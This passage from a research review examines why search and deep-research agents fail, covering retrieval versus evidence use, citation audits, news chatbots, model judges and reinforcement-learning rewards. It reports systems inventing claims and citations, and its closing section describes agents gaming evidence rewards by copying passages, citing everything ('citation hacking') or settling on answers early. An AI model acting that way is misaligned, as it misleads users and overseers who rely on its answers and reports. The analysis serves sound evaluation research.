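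A simpler agent built on GPT-4.1, which judged each paper in a separate call, dropped far fewer of the target papers it found. Its searches returned 46% of the target papers, and it listed 41%. Kim and colleagues say that both agents dropped many of the papers they found, but the percentages they cite overstate how much the agents dropped. The agents listed only 57% and 48% of the target papers that a separate retriever had placed in its top 100. However, each of the agents' own searches returned only ten papers, so they never saw many of those target papers.

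Both agents missed target papers mostly because their searches never returned them. About two thirds of the target papers they saw came from the first search, which used the research question word for word. Later searches added little and sometimes drifted off the subject. For a question about how agents can use past experience, the GPT-4.1 agent went on to search for transfer learning in general, and none of its searches returned a target paper. When Kim and colleagues let this agent read beyond the abstracts, recall changed by at most 0.04, which suggests that the main difficulty was knowing what to look for.

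### When a retrieval gap begins with an ignored lead

What an agent searches for next often depends on how it interpreted earlier results. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-5.5 did substantially better. Both models sometimes searched for a candidate that came from memory or from a loosely related document. On questions that only GPT-5.5 got right, it tended to drop a candidate that didn't fit and return to the original clues, while Opus 4.7 kept searching for the same candidate. If such a search never reaches a gold document, it counts as a retrieval gap, even though the problem started when the agent failed to draw the right conclusion from results it already had.

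An agent can also misread the question. One question in the study by Liu and colleagues describes a state by its capital's fifth-tallest building, its population growth and its border with a region of another country. The state is Idaho, and the answer is its state bird, the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the place could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the other clues and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi made almost the same number of searches, 37 to GLM's 38, but checked one US state after another until it reached Idaho.

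Agents also lose some leads after finding them. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of browsing questions about Korea, describes runs in which agents found clues in separate lines of search but never combined them, or attached a fact to the wrong link in a chain. Early results can also influence the rest of the search, as Xiao and Yu found when they changed the order of the first results.

Take a question where page A names a person and page B, the gold document, contains the answer. The agent can write a good query for B only after it has picked up the name from A, so

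P(finds B) = P(finds A) × P(uses A | finds A) × P(finds B | uses A)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. In 100 runs, the agent finds page B in about 50. Of the other 50, it never finds A in 20, finds A but doesn't use it in 24, and uses A but misses B in about 6. If it gives no correct answer in any of those 50 runs, the gold-document rule counts them all as retrieval gaps, although in nearly half of them the agent found A and didn't use it.

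Liu and colleagues' data put a rough limit on how common this could be. In 55% to 67% of each agent's retrieval gaps, no search returned any evidence document. In the rest, the agent found at least one evidence document but no gold document, so it may have missed a lead like the one on page A. If it did so every time, then even for the five agents whose failures are mostly retrieval gaps, only 28% to 43% of failures would have begun with searches that found nothing useful. That assumption is extreme, since some of those agents surely followed the lead and still missed the next page. But whether retrieval accounts for most of these five agents' failures depends on how we classify the runs that found some evidence but no gold document.

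Some utilization gaps should count as search failures, because the agent had found only part of the evidence it needed. The table breaks down Kimi's 30.8 points of failure by what its searches had returned.

| What Kimi's searches had returned | Points of failure |
|---|---|
| Every gold document | 11.4 |
| Some of the gold documents | 4.6 |
| Evidence documents, but no gold document | 5 to 7 |
| No evidence document | 8 to 10 |

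The failures in the two middle rows could have begun with either the search or the use of the evidence. Failures of use account for 11 to 23 of the 30.8 points, depending on how those failures are classified. This range is uncertain because the gold documents may not be sufficient and the annotators may have missed useful pages.

### What a record leaves out

More careful labelling would narrow the range, but it couldn't establish the cause. A trajectory can show that an agent received page A, wrote its next query about something else and never found page B, but not whether the agent would have found B if it had followed up on A.

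Counting how often a model mentions a page in its written reasoning can understate or overstate how much the page mattered. The page can influence the next query without being mentioned, or the model can cite it in support of an answer it had already chosen.

To find out, researchers would have to copy runs when page A arrives, point out the name in half of the copies, and compare how often the agent then finds page B. This would resemble the experiment in the previous section that restarted runs with a missing passage restored, except that the agent would already have the passage. Both sets of copies would start with the same evidence, so any increase in how often the agent found B would come from better use of A.

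## Studies of research reports and deployed products

Unlike a short answer, which is either right or wrong, a research report can contain hundreds of claims, some with good support and others with none. The system writing it has to choose what to include from many pages, combine sources that may disagree, and cite the right page for each claim. Retrieval gaps are harder to distinguish from utilization gaps in these reports, because no single document contains the answer.

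### Citation precision and recall

BrowseComp-Plus labels the evidence documents for each question, which makes citations simple to test. Chen and colleagues told the agents to cite their sources and compared the cited documents with the evidence documents. Precision is the share of cited documents that are evidence documents, and recall is the share of evidence documents that the agent cites. If a question has six evidence documents and the agent cites three of them plus one irrelevant page, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/6. The table gives results with the neural retriever. The last column is the share of evidence documents that the agent's searches returned.

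| Model | Answers with citations | Citation precision | Citation recall | Search recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.0% | 91.8% | 56.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 83.4% | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4% | 64.9% | 41.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.1% | 58.9% | 42.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.2% | 58.5% | 28.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 20.0% | 6.6% | 7.8% |

Nearly all of o3's citations were relevant, but they covered only 56.2% of the evidence documents. The citation figures apparently leave out answers without citations, so subtracting citation recall from search recall doesn't show how much evidence went unused. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference is negative, which is impossible if an agent cites only documents it has found. o3 cited something in 78.0% of its answers, and counting the rest as zero lowers its citation recall to 44%. GPT-5 almost always cited something,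 so its figures are easier to compare. It found 79% of the evidence documents and cited about 61%, or roughly three quarters of what it found.

Leaving out the other quarter isn't necessarily a mistake. A question has about three gold documents on average, and one may be enough to support the answer. High precision doesn't guarantee good citations, because a document can be relevant to the question without supporting the sentence that cites it.

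Citation precision also depends on the search engine, since bad search results can lead to bad citations. When BM25 replaced the neural retriever, GPT-5's precision fell from 83.4% to 71.8% and GPT-4.1's from 58.5% to 37.0%.

### What goes wrong in long reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in about 1,000 reports by deep research systems. A team at the electronics company OPPO built a benchmark called FINDER from 100 research tasks in an earlier benchmark. Experts specified the scope, length and format of each report and wrote checklists with 419 items in total.

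The team's taxonomy, DEFT, has 14 types of failure. Five language models proposed types from records of the systems' work, and human experts refined them on samples. Of all the failures found, the team assigned 28.1% to reasoning, 33.1% to retrieval and 38.8% to generation. The most common type, at 19.0%, was invented content, such as methods or references that sound professional but have no factual support.

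The three headings follow the stages of writing a report, so they don't separate finding evidence from using it. About half of the "retrieval" failures happened after the system had found something. Regrouping the 14 types makes this distinction clearer.

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Searching too little | 16.3% |
| Mishandling, poorly combining or not cross-checking what was found | 16.8% |
| Inventing content | 19.0% |
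| Misunderstanding the request or departing from it | 21.3% |
| Shallow or narrow analysis, rigid planning, weak rigour | 21.9% |
| Repetition and poor organisation | 4.8% |

Searching too little and mishandling the results are about equally common, so the comparison depends largely on how we count invented content. The OPPO team found that invented content tended to occur with insufficient searching. A system that has no figures for a section it must write may make some up. Search would account for about 35% of failures if missing evidence caused all the invented content, and 16% if it caused none. Almost half of the failures are in the last three rows, which concern the request, the analysis or the writing and reveal little about search or evidence.

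The totals also hide large differences between systems. The team turns the number of failures in each category into a score:

score = 100 × cos(failures / 100 × π / 2)

Solving for the number of failures gives these counts for the 100 tasks.

| System | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 |
| o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 |
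| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80 | 80 | 69 |

Most of Kimi K2's failures were in generation, while o3 Deep Research had about as many failures in retrieval as in generation. The overall share of each type of failure therefore depends on which systems the study included.

The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels against those of four human experts. Agreement was high, averaging 0.82 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the comparison covered only two open systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash could still be lenient towards reports by another Gemini model, which had the fewest failures in the table.

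*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied more on human experts, who wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests. The criteria cover what a good report should include and the mistakes it should avoid. The leading products, including those from OpenAI and Google, met less than 68% of the criteria on average. The researchers mainly blame missed implicit context and poor reasoning about retrieved information. But when a report leaves out an important point, we can't tell from the criteria whether the system never found it or found it and dropped it.

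### Checking every plan, search and summary

To see where errors enter, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined the work behind the reports. They reconstructed runs of five commercial products from what the products' web pages displayed, and added an open system from Salesforce. They divided each run into rounds of planning, searching and summarising, then split the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims. Their taxonomy is called PING, for propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding errors. A program based on language models applies the labels as follows:

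- A claim is misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does.
- A claim is fabricated if no retrieved page supports it. For claims made along the way, the program also accepts support from earlier claims that passed the check.
- An intent error is an action that misreads the request, or a condition in the request that no action addresses.
- A propagation error is an action that builds on an earlier fabricated claim.

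The label "fabricated" can be too strong, because it also covers true statements from the model's memory that none of the recorded pages contain.

Noise-induced errors are cases where the system retrieved relevant material but didn't use it. The program groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. A group counts as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim. Each unused group adds a penalty of

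size × (number of lower-ranked groups used) / rank

For example, if an unused group of six passages ranks second and the system used three lower-ranked groups, the unused group adds 6 × 3 / 2 = 9 to the total penalty. The noise score is the total penalty divided by the highest possible total.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected conditions | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
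| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.10 |

OpenAI's system addressed the most conditions but fabricated twice as many claims as it misattributed. The Salesforce system misattributed more claims than it fabricated, often citing the wrong page for a claim that another page supported, and it neglected more than a quarter of the conditions. Its low noise score probably reflects a narrower search, which leaves less material to ignore. Grok left the largest amount of relevant material unused. Propagation errors made up less than 2% of actions in every system that displayed its plans.

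These rates are not typical of everyday use. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other agents had made the most errors on them, and altered the remaining 25 so that no correct answer existed.

Zhan and colleagues also found that the systems mostly used material from early searches, even when later results were more relevant to the request. They suggest that systems stop attending to new information once the context is full. But a relevant page found late may only repeat what the system has already found, as often happened in the runs that Liu and colleagues recorded. Zhan and colleagues measured relevance to the request, which doesn't show whether a page added new information.

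Among highly relevant groups of passages, the systems ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. This difference could have a simpler explanation than the one Zhan and colleagues give, which is a preference for information that many passages repeat. A group counts as used if a system uses even one of its passages, so large groups have more chances. If a system used each passage with a probability of 10%, whatever its content, it would use 19% of groups of two and 65% of groups of ten.

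### Chatbots and the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that search is the main problem in products. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. In a one-day test without answer options, average accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower.

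Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant material, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a relevant source with different details | 32.7% |
| Had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
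| Misread the correct source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or dropped a qualifier | 3.3% |

Suzgun and colleagues add the first two rows and conclude that retrieval causes over 70% of errors. Whether the second row belongs in that total is debatable. One question, in Hindi, was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbots found English sources that gave 10–12%, for a different scope and period. A better search might have returned the Hindi article, but a more careful chatbot might also have noticed that the English figure measured something else and searched again. If we count the second row as a failure to use evidence well, such failures make up 52% of errors and failed searches make up 38.8%.

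Outsiders also can't settle the first row, because they can't see everything a chatbot's search returned, and the links in Gemini's citations hide even the address of the page. If the search returned the right article and the model did not use it, the error can look like a failed search. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that models write the queries and select the sources, so some "retrieval" errors are the model's own. The classification is also uncertain. All three judges agreed on the cause of 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4%, each judge chose a different cause, and a fixed order of priority determined which one was recorded.

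The results for Hindi are better evidence of a search problem. Accuracy was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% in every other language, although the chatbots wrote and reasoned well in Hindi. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Some of this may be due to the test, because all the queries came from servers in the United States. The Hindi questions also covered more local news, which the chatbots answered less accurately in every language.

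Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots compare what they find with what the user asked, by changing one detail in questions about US and Canadian news. One article, for example, credited a figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform, but the question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure. The correct choice was that there was not enough information, so a chatbot that found the right article and answered 53% was wrong. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions now scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out the false detail in 78% of cases but chose the correct option in only 46%. The test had only 100 questions per model, but it suggests that misreading was rare in the main test partly because those questions required little checking.

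For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. It found serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) in 31% and serious accuracy problems in 20%.

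Gemini accounted for much of the total number of replies with serious sourcing problems. The EBU and BBC found such problems in 72% of Gemini's replies and in less than 25% of the replies from each of the other three assistants. If all four gave the same number of replies, the average for the other three was about 17%.

The 45% figure is compatible with the accuracy of over 90% that several chatbots reached a few months later. The journalists judged whole replies, and a reply can state the right fact but credit it to the wrong source. They were also judging older models. It's impossible to tell from their ratings whether a chatbot credited the wrong source because it never found the right one.

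There are signs of improvement. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of replies had significant problems in the BBC's own study of February 2025, compared with 37% in the later one. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly, according to the German broadcaster DW, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results in July.

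### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audits citations sentence by sentence in AI search engines and deep research products. Its program splits each answer into statements, downloads the sources the product lists, and uses GPT-5 to check whether each source supports each statement.

In their illustration, an answer has seven statements and five sources. Six of the statements are relevant to the question. The answer contains seven citations, of which four point to a source that supports the statement. Altogether, ten pairs of statement and source match. The main measures are

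citation accuracy = correct citations / all citations = 4/7

citation thoroughness = correct citations / all matching pairs = 4/10

unsupported statements = relevant statements without any supporting source / relevant statements = 1/6

Citation accuracy and thoroughness correspond to precision and recall, but they measure whether sources support individual statements rather than whether they are relevant to the question as a whole. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the products. The share of unsupported statements was 74.6% for You.com's deep research mode and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

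*DeepTRACE*, the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, found 97.5% of Perplexity's claims unsupported, while Zhan and colleagues found about 10% unsupported. Zhan and colleagues accepted support from any page in the recorded run and included claims made before the final report, whereas *DeepTRACE* checked only the listed sources and couldn't download about 15% of them. The requests also differed, and the product may have changed, but the two results are still hard to reconcile. The OPPO team measured Perplexity's citation accuracy at 5.25%, far below the lowest score in *DeepTRACE*. Because these measurements differ so much, none of them is a dependable error rate for the product.

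### How far to trust model judges

Most of these studies use language models to judge the evidence, because people can't check tens of thousands of claims. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on planted errors. They took finished reports and records of research runs, and had a language model insert one error into each and leave everything else unchanged. Two people confirmed that the edited version contained the error and the original didn't. A judge then scored the two versions separately, and passed if it scored the original higher.

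gpt-oss-120B had the highest pass rate for reasoning errors (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest for both tool-use errors (54.5%) and errors in reports (47.5%). Equal scores count as a failure, so a pass rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge usually preferred the worse report. But a judge that scores both reports equally has missed the planted error, and is likely to miss similar errors in real reports.

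Judges did better when they scored a report piece by piece. With a list of criteria, GPT-5.4's success rate on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. This favours checking single claims, as Zhan and colleagues did, over scoring whole reports.

Checks of single claims can still exaggerate a rare problem. Let t be the true share of unsupported claims, d the chance that the judge recognises one, and f the chance that it wrongly rejects a supported claim. The audit will report

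t × d + (1 − t) × f

The program that Zhan and colleagues used to verify claims was 87.3% accurate on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. Suppose 5% of a system's claims are unsupported and the program misjudges 12.7% of both supported and unsupported claims. It would flag 0.05 × 0.873 + 0.95 × 0.127 = 16% of the claims as unsupported, which is higher than the fabrication rate they reported for any of the six systems they tested. The program was 95.2% accurate on another dataset, and a second check should remove some false alarms. But the six systems' rates, which range from 9.8% to 15.1%, are too close together to support a ranking.

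LLM judges also disagree with experts about which report is better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared their verdicts on pairs of deep research reports. Giving GPT-5.2 written criteria raised its agreement with the experts from 47% to 71% on an existing set of Chinese reports, but only from 36% to 44% on a new set in Chinese and English. The experts sometimes rated two reports as equal, and the judge counted as agreeing only if it did the same.

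By contrast, *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a test in which five people with research experience approved 97.5% of a judge's decisions. They read ten reports along with the judge's scores and explanations, and marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable. This test is much easier to pass because the reviewers didn't score the reports independently, and more than one score can seem reasonable for the same report. They could approve a score that came with a sensible explanation even if the judge had missed a claim that its source doesn't support.

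## Experiments that train models to use evidence

If search agents fail because they use evidence badly, training them to use it better should raise their accuracy even when they receive the same documents. Search-R1 can't test this prediction, because its reward depends only on the final answer. Later researchers kept a reward for the answer, added a second term for using evidence well, and compared models trained with and without that term.

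Most of these comparisons keep the search engine the same, but the models retrieve different documents. A model that reads better also writes better queries, so a higher score may come from better searching.

### A reward for extracting the answer

AutoRefine, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, propose, changes Search-R1's loop in two ways. After each search, the model has to summarise the relevant parts of the results before it continues. The reward then gives partial credit for a useful summary:

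- the F1 score of the final answer, if the answer shares any words with the reference;
- 0.1, if it shares none but the summaries contain the full reference answer;
- 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 170,000 questions from NQ and HotpotQA, using the same retriever and copy of Wikipedia as Search-R1. The table shows average exact match across seven datasets as they added the two parts.

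| Training | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward, no summaries | 0.312 | 0.333 |
| Answer reward, with summaries | 0.376 | 0.360 |
| Answer reward and partial credit, with summaries | 0.405 | 0.396 |

The partial credit added 0.029 for the base model and 0.036 for the instruct model. Requiring summaries added 0.064 for the base model, more than twice as much as the partial credit did.

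Nearly all of that 0.064 came from questions that need several steps. On the three single-step datasets, the summaries changed the average by only 0.001. The summaries probably help mainly by getting the model to notice what is missing and search again, because better reading of noisy results should have helped on single-step questions too. In support of this, Shi and colleagues found that the summaries led to more frequent and more successful searches.

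Comparing the full method with Search-R1 better shows how much the reading improved. On single-step questions, about 70% of searches by either 3B base model returned a passage with the answer. AutoRefine averaged 0.512 and Search-R1 0.472, so AutoRefine gained four points with about equally good search results. On multi-step questions, AutoRefine's searches succeeded more than half the time, 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the other methods' searches, and it averaged 0.325 against Search-R1's 0.191. Most of the improvement therefore came on the questions where searching had also improved.

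AutoRefine beat Search-R1 by 0.093 with the 3B base model but by only 0.047 with the 7B one. Jin and colleagues reported a higher score for their own 7B Search-R1 than Shi and colleagues did. Compared with that higher score, AutoRefine's gain is only 0.024.

### Two runs that the rewards rank differently

Suppose two runs try to answer the earlier question about where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. Run A finds nothing useful and answers "McComb, Mississippi" from memory. Run B finds the right passage and notes in its summary that Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and grew up in Kentwood, Louisiana, but it answers "Kentwood, Louisiana".

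| Reward | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 0 |
| Answer appears in the summaries | 0 | 1 |
| AutoRefine's combination | 1 | 0.1 |

The answer reward is higher for A, and the evidence reward is higher for B. AutoRefine combines the two but still gives A the higher reward. A correct answer from memory earns full reward, because partial credit for evidence applies only to runs that answer incorrectly.

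Its effect on those runs can be larger than 0.1 suggests. AutoRefine trains with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If run B is in a group with four runs that score 0, the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so B's advantage is

(0.1 − 0.02) / 0.04 = 2

The advantage would also be 2 if the partial credit were 1. When every run in a group is wrong, training reinforces run B, including its wrong answer, as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct run in a group.

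### A reward for supported reasoning

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, avoid this by giving wrong answers nothing. Their method, C-GRPO, is meant for long searches on the live web. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts about unnamed people, places or things. The bread question, for instance, would yield one fact about the co-author in West Bengal and another about the co-author with a PhD. A fact counts only if the agent's final response names everything the fact refers to, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the answer. With r as the share of facts that pass, the reward is

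R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × (r / r_max)

where O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_max is the highest share in the group, and α is 0.3. A correct answer without any supported facts scores 0.7, and the best-supported correct answer scores 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to imitate 832 trajectories from a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning on 2,234 synthetic questions with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The table gives the models' BrowseComp scores at context lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

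| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.7% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Then outcome reward | 12.9% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Then outcome and citation reward | 13.9% | 17.5% | 17.9% | 24.8% |

With the longer context, reinforcement learning on outcomes alone made the 30B model worse than it had been after imitation training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the agents learned, which was to settle on an answer after checking only some of the clues. This works when the context is short but fails on harder questions. Tool calls fell during this training. With the citation reward, they dropped at first but then kept rising, because the reward made the agents check more clues and therefore search more.

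On a set of BrowseComp questions with about ten facts each, the 30B model's answers had on average 4.5 supported and connected facts after imitation training, 4.0 after outcome training and 5.2 with the citation reward. The 5.2 is less impressive than it looks, because the citation reward directly trained the model to include such facts.

When the researchers also gave the citation reward to wrong answers, the 4B model's score at 128,000 tokens fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below the 14.7% it reached with the outcome reward alone. They attribute the drop to wrong runs, such as run B, getting positive advantages when their group has few correct runs. Yet AutoRefine also rewards some wrong runs and benefits from it. One possible reason for the difference is that AutoRefine checks whether the summaries contain the right answer, while C-GRPO's fact check never compares the named entities with the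 reference, so a well-documented case for a wrong answer can pass.

### A reward for information gained

The other approach is to score every search by how much it helps. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), measure how likely the model is to produce the correct answer before and after each turn:

rₜ = P(answer | run up to turn t) − P(answer | run up to turn t − 1)

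P is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The reward for the last turn is instead the F1 score of the final answer. Suppose the probability of "McComb, Mississippi" is 0.05 at the start, 0.10 after the passage about the perfume and 0.80 after the one about Spears's birth. The two searches receive rewards of 0.05 and 0.70, and a third search on the location of McComb receives almost none.

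The models were the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and they searched with Google for up to ten turns. The table gives average F1 on the seven datasets.

| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The 15-point gain is by far the largest in this section, but it isn't good evidence that the model reads better. The reward for a turn goes to the reasoning and the query that led to the passage, so it mostly trains the model to search. The per-turn reward also gives GRPO a training signal when every run in a group gets the same final reward. Wang and colleagues found that this happened often, especially with the smaller model.

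*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) shows how damaging identical rewards can be. The agent wrote no queries and only chose which documents to read from a fixed pool. With the outcome reward alone, a 3B model reached an F1 of 0.430 on HotpotQA and then collapsed until every output was malformed. Every run then received the same penalty, so the rewards could not help the model recover. With information gain added, the model reached an F1 of 0.518. Dou used only two runs per question, which makes identical rewards more likely, so the collapse may be less common with more runs per question.

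Wang and colleagues' 3B baseline also looks weak. Zeng and colleagues trained the same two models on outcomes alone, using Wikipedia instead of Google, and reported an F1 of 44.0 for the 3B model and 54.6 for the 7B model on the same seven datasets. IGPO would lead those baselines by about four points at both sizes. The comparison is rough because the search engines differ, but it brings IGPO much closer to the other methods.

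### Training the ranker as well

Those two baselines come from the experiments on CoSearch, whose oracle ranking an earlier section described. CoSearch itself trains a ranker and the agent at the same time. The ranker, a 7-billion-parameter language model, reads 50 passages for each query and passes five to the agent.

GRPO needs several outputs for the same input, but each run of the agent sends the ranker different queries. Zeng and colleagues therefore group queries from the same question that share most of their words, and drop groups with fewer than three queries. The ranker's reward is the average of Hit@1, Hit@3 and Hit@5, where Hit@k is 1 if a passage with the answer is among the top k and 0 otherwise. If the highest-ranked passage with the answer is third, the average is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and if it is fourth, the average is 0.33. When the average exceeds 0.5, the reward also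 includes the agent's F1 score. If none of the 50 passages contains the answer, the reward is the F1 score alone.

| Agent | No ranker | Ranker trained beforehand, then frozen | Ranker trained with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.440 | 0.460 | 0.471 |
| 7B | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.568 |

For the 3B agent, about two thirds of the gain came from having a trained ranker of any kind. When the ranker's reward was only the agent's score, without the relevance part, the 7B agent averaged 0.546 across the seven datasets, the same as with no ranker. An outcome reward was evidently too indirect for the ranker to learn from.

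The next table compares the gains over training on outcomes alone. Each row gives the gain from the whole method, except the AutoRefine row, which gives the gain from the partial credit only.

| Method | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine's partial credit | exact match, seven datasets | 2.9 (3B base), 3.6 (3B instruct) |
| IGPO | F1, seven datasets | 15.3 (3B), 6.8 (7B) |
| CoSearch | F1, seven datasets | 3.1 (3B), 2.2 (7B) |
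| C-GRPO | BrowseComp, 128k context | 2.8 (4B), 5.9 (30B) |

Excluding IGPO, which had a weak baseline, rewarding the use of evidence helped about as much as training the search side. The two are also hard to separate. For example, CoSearch's ranker is a language model that reasons about which passages matter, so in a sense it gave the 3B agent a second, larger reader.

### The same documents before and after training

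In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the prediction directly. For each question, they gave models from different stages of training the same single document and compared the answers. The model trained to answer correctly after its own searches did best. So an outcome reward improves the use of evidence even without a separate reward term for it.

Jiang and colleagues' results for Search-R1 help show how large this effect is. They gave an untrained 3B model the documents that their reproduction of Search-R1 had retrieved. The table averages scores on three multi-step datasets and leaves out the other two, because their published scores for this condition are identical, probably by mistake. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

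| Documents | Model that answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | untrained 3B model | 19.7% |
| Search-R1's searches | untrained 3B model | 22.1% |
| Search-R1's searches | Search-R1 | 26.0% |

Search-R1's documents added 2.4 points, and its way of answering added 3.9. Some of the 3.9 points may come from answering from memory and from reasoning between searches. Better searching can't explain them, because the documents are the same in the last two rows.

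Jiang and colleagues regard this improvement as a problem, because they want an agent that finds documents for some other model to read. In their analysis of Search-R1's training, searching and answering improved together at first, but later the model earned more reward mainly by using its documents better. They therefore added a second stage of training, in which a frozen model answers from the agent's documents:

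R = EM(frozen model's answer) + 0.5 × Hit

EM is 1 if that answer is correct, and Hit is 1 if the agent's run contains the reference answer anywhere. Lin and colleagues list a similar reward in R-Search, a system where a second model answers from the evidence and the agent is rewarded according to that answer's F1.

With a frozen 3B reader, average accuracy on five datasets rose from 24.8% before training to 26.6% after the first stage and 29.2% after the second. With a 7B reader, it rose from 27.0% to 29.8% and then 31.9%. The reader never changed, so these gains must come from the documents, though longer training may explain part of the second gain. In the single-document test, the second stage made the agent's own answers worse. The choice of reward partly determines whether a small model improves at finding useful documents or at answering from them.

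### How agents can game an evidence reward

A reward for evidence depends on something a program can measure, and an agent may find an easier way to produce it than the intended one. Under AutoRefine, an agent could earn the reward by copying every passage into its summaries. Copying would earn even more under the similar rule in *SIGHT* (2026), which gives 0.2 when the extracted evidence contains the answer. AutoRefine's agents don't seem to have copied everything, because their summaries were 100 to 200 tokens long, while the retrieved documents had at least 600.

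Quoting is a more serious risk when the reward measures dependence on the retrieved text. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, take the reasoning and query that the model wrote after a search and compute how likely they were with the passages visible and with them masked:

s = (1 / m) × [log P(next step | passages visible) − log P(next step | passages masked)]

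where m is the number of tokens in the step. The aim is to stop agents from settling on an answer from memory and searching only to confirm it. Guo and colleagues report that such behaviour became less common and that a 7B model did better on most of seven datasets.

But a copied sentence scores very well on this measure. Suppose a copied token has a probability of 0.9 with the passage visible and 0.01 without it, which contributes log 90 = 4.5. A token in which the model draws a conclusion might go from 0.3 to 0.6 and contribute log 2 = 0.7. A step that only quotes then averages 4.5 per token, while one that is half quotation and half reasoning averages 2.6. Following a false document would also score well. The main safeguard is the separate reward for the final answer, which an agent loses if quoting or trusting a false document leads it to answer incorrectly.

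Agents can also game citation rewards by citing everything they retrieved, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls "citation hacking" and counters with a penalty for irrelevant citations. Zhang and colleagues consider at most 20 cited pages when computing the reward. When they removed the requirement that each fact connect to the answer, agents learned to name people or places that fit a single clue but were unrelated to the answer, and the 4B model's BrowseComp score dropped from 17.5% to 15.1%.

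*SEEDS* (2026) rewards agents for opening the right documents. It counts only text that the surrounding program inserted, so an agent can't earn the reward by writing its own "search results". Jiang and colleagues tried rewarding agents for retrieving varied passages, but the agents retrieved more irrelevant ones, and the researchers abandoned the reward.

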